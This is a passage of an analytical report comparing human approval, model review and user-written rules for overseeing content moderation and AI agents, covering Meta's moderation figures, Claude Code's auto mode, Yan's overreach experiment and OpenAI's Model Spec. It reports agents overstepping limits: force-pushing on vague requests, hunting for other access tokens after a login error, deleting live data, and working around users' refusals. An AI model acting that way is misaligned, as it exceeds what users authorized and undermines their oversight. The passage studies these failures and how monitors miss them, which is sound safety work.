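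To see missed harms, we have to look at prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. Meta estimates it from samples. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this partly to more sharing and partly to the work to reduce mistakes. The prevalence of bullying and harassment rose by about 0.01 percentage points.

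Meta called these increases small, and as a share of all views they are. But 0.09 percent is about 40 percent higher than before the change, and by the third quarter the figure had reached 0.19 to 0.20 percent, about three times the level before the change. It fell to 0.15 to 0.16 percent in the fourth quarter, after Meta adjusted its automated detection (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026).

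We can't attribute the whole increase to the new policy. Meta says reviewers had received better training by the third quarter and labeled the samples differently, so some of the rise may only reflect changes in measurement. But Meta also linked both the rise in prevalence early in 2025 and the fall at the end of the year to how actively its software searched for violent content. The new approach probably let more of it through, though how much more is unclear.

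SMEX, a digital-rights organization based in Lebanon, suspects that the official figures understate the harm, because a system that looks for less will detect less. This objection is strong against counts of removals but weaker against prevalence, which Meta estimates by sampling views whether or not its software flagged anything. However, if a company also loosens its rules, harmful posts that it now permits no longer count toward prevalence.

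The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated moderation. Meta moved its other reports to a half-yearly schedule in 2026 to match the law's timetable. Companies' error rates are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. YouTube's figures for spring 2020 would give an error rate of 1.4 percent if we divide reinstatements by removals, but 50 percent if we divide them by appeals. Meta uses a different measure, precision, which it estimates from samples. None of these rates includes the harmful posts that stayed up.

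A moderation system's error rate can rise briefly even when its average is steady. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period.

### Language models that read the rules

Older classifiers learn from thousands of labeled posts, not from the written rules, so when a company changes a rule, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the model. In model review, a company instead gives a language model the written policy and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. The company can then change a rule by editing the text. Model review serves the purpose of Willner's rulebook, which was to apply the same words to every post wherever it comes from.

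A model can also use context that an image bank ignores, such as a caption showing that a picture of a swastika comes from a history lesson. It has no access to context outside the post, such as the history between a bully and a victim. And if it applies a sentence in the policy wrongly, it may repeat the error in every similar case, whereas a thousand reviewers would make different mistakes.

Meta is moving quickly in this direction. In one of its tests, language models did better than both its existing software and human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June 2026. 凤凰网科技's summary of the Financial Times' reporting, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), is more cautious than Hutchinson's headline, saying that human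 review could fall by more than 90 percent for some types of content and that people usually handle appeals.

In November 2026 Meta said its latest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. But employees told The Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed (summarized in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). According to the same Guardian article, some review teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

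Meta has an interest in showing that the change works, and employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs have reasons to think it doesn't. Both could be right, because Meta's figure is an average. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language. If the AI makes 20 percent fewer mistakes than they do on nine-tenths of posts, and 50 percent more on the remaining tenth, in languages it handles badly, then it makes 13 percent fewer overall. Separate error rates for each language would show whether this is happening.

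## Coding agents: approving each command or leaving it to a model

Developers who use a coding agent judge the actions it proposes to take on their own computers before it carries them out, whereas Meta's reviewers judge what strangers have already posted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace developers' approval with review by a model. The company cited an experiment in which people caught 14 percent of dangerous commands and a model caught 89 percent.

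### How Claude Code decides on a command

A coding agent works in a loop. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a failing test. A language model proposes an action, such as reading a file, changing a line or running a command in the shell, the text interface programmers use to control a computer. Software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. A long task can involve hundreds of actions.

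Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order before running it, according to Anthropic's documentation. It first compares the action with any rules that the user or their employer has written. If no rule matches, the next step depends on the mode. In auto mode, Anthropic's name for model review, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions, and a second model reviews everything else, mostly shell commands and network access. In manual mode, the user has to approve those other actions and most edits.

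| Step | Who wrote the criterion | Who applies it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rules | User or employer | Software | Hard limit, unless someone edits the settings |
| Allow rules | User or employer | Software | Fixed criterion |
| Reading files, editing the project (auto mode) | Anthropic | Software | Fixed criterion |
| Other actions in auto mode | Anthropic, with the user's additions | Second model | Model review |
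| Other actions in manual mode | Nobody | User | Approval |

Unlike a Patriot crew, users in manual mode can take as long as they like over each command, but the number of requests puts pressure on them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who found that approving commands defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

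A deny rule is the only prohibition in this system that is certain to hold. If a user types "don't push" into the conversation, the second model treats the sentence as a reason to block. But the model relies on rereading the conversation at every check, so the prohibition can be lost if the sentence disappears when the software condenses a long conversation. The prohibitions that failed in the PocketOS and Replit cases were also only text instructions.

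Many prohibitions can't become deny rules, though, because a deny rule can only recognize a command, a file path or a web domain. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains. An automated count in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) found a matching built-in control for only 16.6 percent of the security rules developers had written for Claude Code, and human checks suggested that even this figure was much too high. A person or a model has to judge the remaining cases as they come up.

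### The two-stage review

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, the second model receives written instructions with more than twenty rules about which actions to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, switching off security logs or skipping a required review. One of the examples is an agent that gets a login error and searches the computer for other access tokens, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did.

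In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again in a second stage, reasoning step by step. In both stages it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

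Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions stopped (false alarms) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions let through (missed harms) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 but let through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. In the first section's invented example, 20 of 10,000 actions were harmful and a missed harm counted as much as 1,000 false alarms. With those numbers, the errors would be equivalent to about 2,170 false alarms with the first stage alone and about 3,440 with both stages, so adding the second stage would make the result worse. It would help only if a missed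 harm counted for less than about 390 false alarms.

It is still worth having because, at a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent, a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4 percent. People who had chosen auto mode to avoid interruptions might then switch off all checks, which in the example means a loss of 20,000 units.

The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

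### Reading a vague request as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes waiting to join the main code), and the agent proposes a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The command is related to the request, but the user never asked for it. In other misses, the model treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

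User authorization is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the model has to decide in each case what counts as authorization. Anthropic's current documentation brings it closer to a rule by requiring the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous before a block is cleared. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. This should prevent some unauthorized actions that the model would otherwise allow, but it will also block actions that users meant to authorize in general terms.

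Outside tests suggest that vague requests are still auto mode's main weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent innocent but loosely worded requests, such as canceling "my stale job" where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through about four-fifths of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. Some were file edits, which the fixed rules approve without review, but the model also approved most of the unauthorized actions it did review. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing this result with the 17 percent, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader set of tasks and recorded harm in 14.8 percent of them with auto mode and 19.7 percent with no approval step, though it used another company's model as the reviewer.

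### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

These results compare auto mode with a perfect check or no check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared it with people. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and approved or refused its commands as usual. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, but the command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

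The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
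| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers check commands after the model would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands but only 5 percent of those the model had missed, so people and the model tended to overlook the same ones, much like the successive reviewers of the Minab target.

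The experiment also measured approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests. The model's refusal rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

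But fatigue explains only a small part of the result. Even early in a session, the testers missed 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Fewer requests or more breaks might have brought them back to catching 17 percent, still far below 89 percent.

### Would careful reviewers do better?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had reasons to want this result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests than those who don't. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval doesn't produce safe behavior, but points out that auto mode still let 11 percent of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's claims about resistance to deliberate attacks.

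The testers also had little to lose, because the projects were not their own and a deleted database would have caused no real harm. A developer at PocketOS might have recognized the name of the live database at once. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were "clearly dangerous", so the results provide little evidence about borderline cases. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

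Everyday use offers some support for the experiment, but less than Anthropic suggests. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, which the company sees as a sign of reflexive clicking. But when most commands are harmless, we should expect a high approval rate from both careful and careless users. If one request in 500 were harmful, for example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 percent.

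Anthropic conceded in March that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August it still recommended that people review important changes to live systems themselves. It is hard to say how many users are that careful. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in such surveys.

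Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70 percent compared with 43 percent). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which they might need to do because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more commands.

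Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of an agent's changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs made developers more careful or whether those who were already careful tended to inspect them.

Some developers may well catch more than 89 percent of dangerous commands in a system they know. We can't identify them from the experiment, since one refusal doesn't show that a tester would have refused the next dangerous command. But the objection supports keeping approval only for a few people and a few systems. Independent evidence also suggests that approval often fails in practice. In one 113-person experiment, people had explicitly approved most of the agents' overreaching actions.

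Without auto mode, many users still did not review commands carefully. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run any program it wrote in a language such as Python. These users had replaced their own judgment with a fixed criterion that allowed almost everything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on.

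### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

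These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged. If each mode produced 63 sessions with serious unrequested harm, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives an agent more chances to do something that looks suspicious but is harmless. To rule out this explanation for the gap, we would need to know how many sessions of each kind took place and how many the systems flagged.

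Users had also chosen their own mode. A developer working on a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was risky, and serious harm is more likely in such work whichever mode is used. Someone trying out an idea in an empty folder could use auto mode with little at stake.

The grading is also a problem, because an action counted as unrequested harm only if the user hadn't clearly asked for it, and auto mode's most common mistake is misjudging whether the user asked for an action. If the grading model also read "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, it would have left some of auto mode's mistakes out of the count. The production data are therefore consistent with the experiment but add little to it.

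### Why people reject plans but not commands

Users of Claude Code can ask for a plan before the agent changes anything. They reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely.

Some of the difference comes from what a rejection means. The option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user say what to change, so choosing it may be more like editing a draft than stopping something harmful. A plan also contains many decisions. If a user objects to 3 percent of individual steps, and the objections are independent, the user will object to at least one step in 39 percent of 16-step plans. People could therefore reject plans 13 times as often as individual steps without paying more attention.

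Still, users probably scrutinize plans better, because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and users know what they wanted. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, and 51 percent because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34 percent had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

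A permission request, by contrast, shows a command and leaves the user to work out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The user has to understand the request, not just make a comparison, and the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment did worst when understanding was required.

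Refusing a command also leaves the agent free to pursue the same approach. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Rejecting the agent's plan would have rejected the whole approach at once, provided the plan had mentioned it.

The first option in Claude Code's plan prompt is usually to approve the plan and continue in auto mode. A person who chooses it has time to read the plan and decide what the agent should do, and a model then checks each command. But a plan can't list every command, because the agent chooses many of them only after seeing the result of the previous one. A step such as "Remove the old test data" may look fine in a plan and still lead to a command that deletes the wrong folder.

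### When more requests make approval less safe

If attention runs out, asking a person about more actions can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simple model. A program gives each proposed action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action, after ℓ earlier requests, is

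r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)]

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points until it reaches 20 percent, after 65 requests in total, and stays there.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 percent of them to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous actions through. Sending all 125 let 57 percent of the dangerous actions through. The additional requests were mostly less dangerous, but they used up attention that the reviewer needed for the dangerous ones. Sending all 125 meant that about 60 arrived when the reviewer was catching only one dangerous action in five, compared with about 15 under the best policy.

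Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says plainly that the result follows from it. No real person reviewed the 125 actions, which were deliberately difficult, and Turan alone decided which were dangerous. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk often disagreed. The cautious one called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The model shows that asking for approval more often can be worse, but a company can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

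The curve measured in Anthropic's experiment can roughly replace the one assumed in Turan's model. Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly. A user who reviews all 100, catching 17 percent of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5 percent in the second, catches about 1.1 of the ten. If a filter sends only the 50 most suspicious commands, including nine of the dangerous ones, a user who stays at 17 percent catches about 1.5. Asking about fewer commands is still better, as in Turan's model, but more than eight dangerous commands get through either way. Saving the reviewer's attention matters a great deal in that model because Turan assumed a reviewer who starts out perfect. With people like Anthropic's testers, much more depends on the filter and on whether it blocks dangerous commands itself.

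### Missing errors with confidence

People may do better when they have time to examine the finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it contained an error that the tests did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

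Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors, or 39 percent. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share, but the tasks are too different to compare directly, since the testers judged commands before they ran and the participants judged finished code. In 34 of the 43 misses, or 79 percent, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company would have learned almost nothing by asking its reviewers whether they were checking properly.

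In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but often their checks could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again showed nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should then have been zero. Participants produced evidence of the error in 35 cases, recognized what it meant in 30 and fixed the error in 26. They fixed two more without such evidence.

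Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task right after one with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and some errors were far easier to find than others, so the difference may be partly chance. If it is real, it weakens the case for relying on user approval, because a good agent produces long runs of correct work between failures.

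Participants improved after seeing their results halfway through the experiment, fixing 28 percent of hidden errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but the checks they made were better aimed at what could go wrong. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues used short laboratory exercises, and nobody has shown that the gain would last through a working week. But companies could try something similar by occasionally planting a harmless fake command among real requests, as Anthropic's vendor did, and telling users afterward whether they caught it.

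## Rules written in advance for AI agents: an experiment and two developers' policies

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people who wrote rules for an AI assistant blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who approved or refused each action. The experiment, run in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software, tested whether such users might write stricter rules than programmers do. The Claude Code users who wrote broad rules in place of approval were mostly programmers who wanted fewer interruptions, whereas people who let an assistant handle their email, travel and shopping can say in ordinary words what they don't want it to do.

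### A day with an assistant

Each participant supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and tidying up travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
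- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- posting publicly about the trip
- reading the participant's bank transactions
- reading the participant's private messages

Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. Eight ran without the participant's approval, and the other ten, including all seven that overreached, were referred to the participant. The model could not block actions itself, as Claude Code's auto mode can.

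In the third design, participants first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never". Five of the necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approving everything | Model review with referral | Own rules |
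|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every design.

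Writing rules saved participants 13 seconds compared with approving everything, a difference small enough to be chance. They spent about 98 of their 129 seconds answering requests, leaving 31 for writing the rules. On a second day, with the rules already written, they would save about 45 seconds if they answered at the same speed.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of them chose it for all four of their rules. The split between "never" and "allow" in the first three rows below follows from Yan's totals.

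| Category | Necessary actions | Overreaching actions | "Ask" | "Never" | "Allow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 1 | 2 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Sending or publishing | 3 | 2 | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleting | 2 | 1 | 29 | 1 | 5 |
| Private information | 0 | 2 | 23 | 10 | 2 |

An "ask" rule fixes when the agent requests approval but leaves the decision until later. Most overreaching actions therefore came back to the rule writers, who approved 133 of the 199 they saw, or 67 percent. People who were asked about every action approved 40 percent of the same actions, and people with model review approved 46 percent. The rule writers had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions, and all 31 who were asked about calling the airport approved it.

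These percentages are not quite comparable. People who had banned a category never saw requests about it, so the participants who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. Counting all 35 rule writers and every overreaching action, including those that a rule settled, avoids this problem. By that count, 60 percent of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40 percent for people asked to approve every action.

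Yan's data don't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risky decisions, and so treated a request as a sign that the system was working. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

Some of them also acted against their earlier views. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, such as whether it should look through their financial accounts to help them budget. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an example, written an "ask" rule for the category and then received a request for the matching overreaching action. Participants approved 24 of those requests, and 17 of the 35 rule writers did so at least once. A "never" rule would have held them to their first answer. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but Yan did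 not ask for their reasons.

### Why so few people wrote firm rules

The categories were too broad for many participants. For example, neither "never" nor "allow" suits someone who doesn't want surprise purchases but does want a ride to the airport. In 66 cases, a participant answered the two example questions in a category differently, and 53 of those cases ended in an "ask" rule. But even when participants answered "never" twice or "allow" twice, only 11 of 22 then wrote the corresponding rule.

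The choice should have been easiest for private information. None of the day's tasks required any, so "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions without hindering any task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants could not know in advance what the tasks would be, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice. If all 35 had chosen "never" here, the group would have blocked 54 percent of overreach instead of 40 percent, still slightly less than people who were asked to approve every action.

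The 26 rules that did settle something decided 46 overreaching actions and blocked 31 of them, or 67 percent. That looks better than approving everything, but it is weak evidence of what firm rules would do for other people, because participants chose their own rules. Someone who bans access to private messages would probably have refused the request anyway. Of the 31 blocked actions, 20 were in the private information category. In the other three categories, firm rules blocked 11 overreaching actions and allowed 11. The "never" rules in those categories also blocked 11 necessary actions, as many as the overreaching actions they stopped.

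Yan suggests narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient or the amount. In this scenario a rule about recipients would have worked well, because the necessary messages went to a dinner host, a roommate and a colleague, while the overreaching ones went to the airport and the public. A spending limit would have failed badly, because a $30 cap would allow the insurance and the lounge pass but block the $35 ride. The ride served the user's goal of getting to the airport and the pass didn't, but a rule about prices can't take that into account.

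The model that sorted the actions did have the day's tasks, and it referred every overreaching action. Blocking the ten actions it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride. As tested, each participant let through an average of 3.2 overreaching actions and stopped 0.3 necessary ones. Blocking would have been better only if an overreaching action was at least about 0.8 times as bad as losing a necessary one. That may be true of reading someone's bank records but probably not of a $12 insurance policy. The model made each decision only once, on 18 scripted actions, so this does not estimate how well such models work in general.

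### What counts as an error

Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. A traveler who hadn't thought of insurance may be glad of the offer, and approval has then worked as intended. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40 percent of the overreaching ones, but this figure overstates their mistakes because not all of those actions were harmful. For example, 88 percent of them approved the airport call, which posed little danger. Without that call, they approved 32 percent of the overreaching actions they saw and the rule writers approved 61 percent, so the difference between the groups doesn't depend on it.

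Another problem is that Yan did not assign all participants at random. The software did so at first, but only 16 of the first 94 usable participants were in the group that wrote rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Yan then recruited 19 more people for the rule-writing group alone. These later recruits did not create the result, because the gap between writing rules and approving everything was larger among the first 94, at 25 points.

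The uneven start is harder to dismiss. If all three designs were equally likely, a split like this would happen by chance about once in 600 times. One possible explanation is that people gave up more often when they had to write rules first. If so, those who stayed may have been more compliant in general, including with the assistant's suggestions.

Yan was the study's only author, so fewer people could catch mistakes in the design, but Yan registered the main analyses before collecting the data. Participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes with an assistant that had no access to their real money or messages. They might have written firmer rules or read the requests more carefully if their own bank accounts had been at stake.

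### Sixty percent here, 14 percent there

In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action refused 60 percent of the overreaching ones, while Anthropic's professional testers refused only 14 percent of dangerous coding commands. Fatigue explains little of the difference, since the testers refused few of these commands even early in their sessions.

Yan's requests were much easier to understand. The consequences of "Read your private messages" are clear from the words, which is often not true of a shell command. Overreach was also common, at seven actions in 18, so anyone paying moderate attention would soon learn to expect it, whereas the testers faced a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Five of Yan's eight opening questions also described an assistant doing something unrequested, such as buying an optional pass, so participants had a strong hint about what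 to look for.

The two groups also had different tasks. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant, and their instructions compared this to supervising a new assistant. The testers were using an agent to write software, and each request delayed their work. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each one mattered, and the comparison doesn't show that laypeople are more careful than programmers.

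If clear descriptions are a large part of the answer, coding tools could help users by stating a command's effect in plain words, but someone or something has to write the description correctly. Yan also built a program that uses a model to sort an assistant's tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule that relied on this sorting failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have covered and stopped 4 percent of the tools it shouldn't have covered. For five of ten difficult tools, the model chose different action labels when it repeated the task. The experiment avoided this problem because Yan had checked the category of every action by hand. In a real product, the reliability of a user's "never" rule would depend on the model that decides what it covers.

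### Limits that programmers set

Programmers can write rules for AI agents that software enforces directly. In the October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues, 50 percent of 107 practitioners said they constrained agents in advance, for example by putting certain folders or commands off limits. More, 69 percent, said they interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, and 52 percent said they checked the result at the end. Many did several of these things, but 40 percent also said they let agents run with little monitoring.

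These practitioners described firmer limits than Yan's participants wrote. About 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, while in Yan's experiment 29 percent banned access to private information. For deleting files, the figures were 23 percent and 3 percent. However, the practitioners were only answering a survey, whereas Yan's participants faced the consequences of their choice for the rest of the session. Since half of Yan's rule writers approved something they had earlier said an assistant should never do, the survey answers probably overstate how firm people are in practice.

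Practitioners were most comfortable when the environment limited the damage an agent could do. About 82 percent were more willing to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 81 percent when it covered a clearly bounded area. Such boundaries work without anyone monitoring them, but they don't keep an agent to its assigned task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It changed others as well, without breaking any rule. More than half of those surveyed wanted finer controls.

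Yan proposes that a tool work out finer rules from a user's past answers, with the user confirming each new rule. Repeated approvals of messages to one person, for example, might become permission to write to that person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a preference. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described reading nothing and shipping the code once it passed a test. A tool that learned from those approvals would turn decisions made under time pressure into a standing rule. Learning only from refusals would be safer, since the mistakes would be false alarms, which users notice and can correct.

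### Different treatment for different actions

OpenAI used three tiers of oversight in Operator, an agent it released in 2025 to carry out tasks on websites. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks altogether. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe these tiers in a report on managing the risks of agents, which accompanies the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

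The first tier is approval and the second is a veto. The third resembles a hard limit, because the user can't give permission, but it works only if the agent recognizes that it should decline the task. The watching tier is also demanding for the user. Someone who watches an agent sort email for twenty minutes has the same dull job as a Patriot operator, though usually with lower stakes.

Tiers like these let a person concentrate on fewer decisions, and regulators are moving in the same direction. Singapore's framework for AI agents calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and anything beyond limits the user has set. Bengio and colleagues also describe "graduated autonomy", in which a company relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible as long as the agent keeps doing the same kind of work. A good record of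 sorting email is weak evidence that an agent will handle money reliably, and a permission it earned earlier can become an outdated criterion when it gets a new tool.

### What developers write for the model itself

All these arrangements apply after an agent has proposed an action. AI companies also try to influence which actions a model proposes. For this, OpenAI uses the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers and users then direct the model within those boundaries.

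The model applies the Spec at every step, usually without anyone watching. No person decides and no second model checks the action, so this is neither live judgment nor model review.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the revision, distinguishes the Spec's hard rules from its defaults. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions, such as the one on helping someone build a bomb. They can override the defaults. For example, the model shouldn't insult users by default, but a user can ask for a roast. OpenAI keeps the number of hard rules small because each one restricts everybody who uses its models. Where neither a hard rule nor a default fits, the Spec lists things to weigh. For example, an agent that might cause side effects should prefer reversible steps, keep its actions in proportion to the goal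 and avoid unpleasant surprises, while still getting the work done.

The October revision puts more weight on judgment. It organizes the Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

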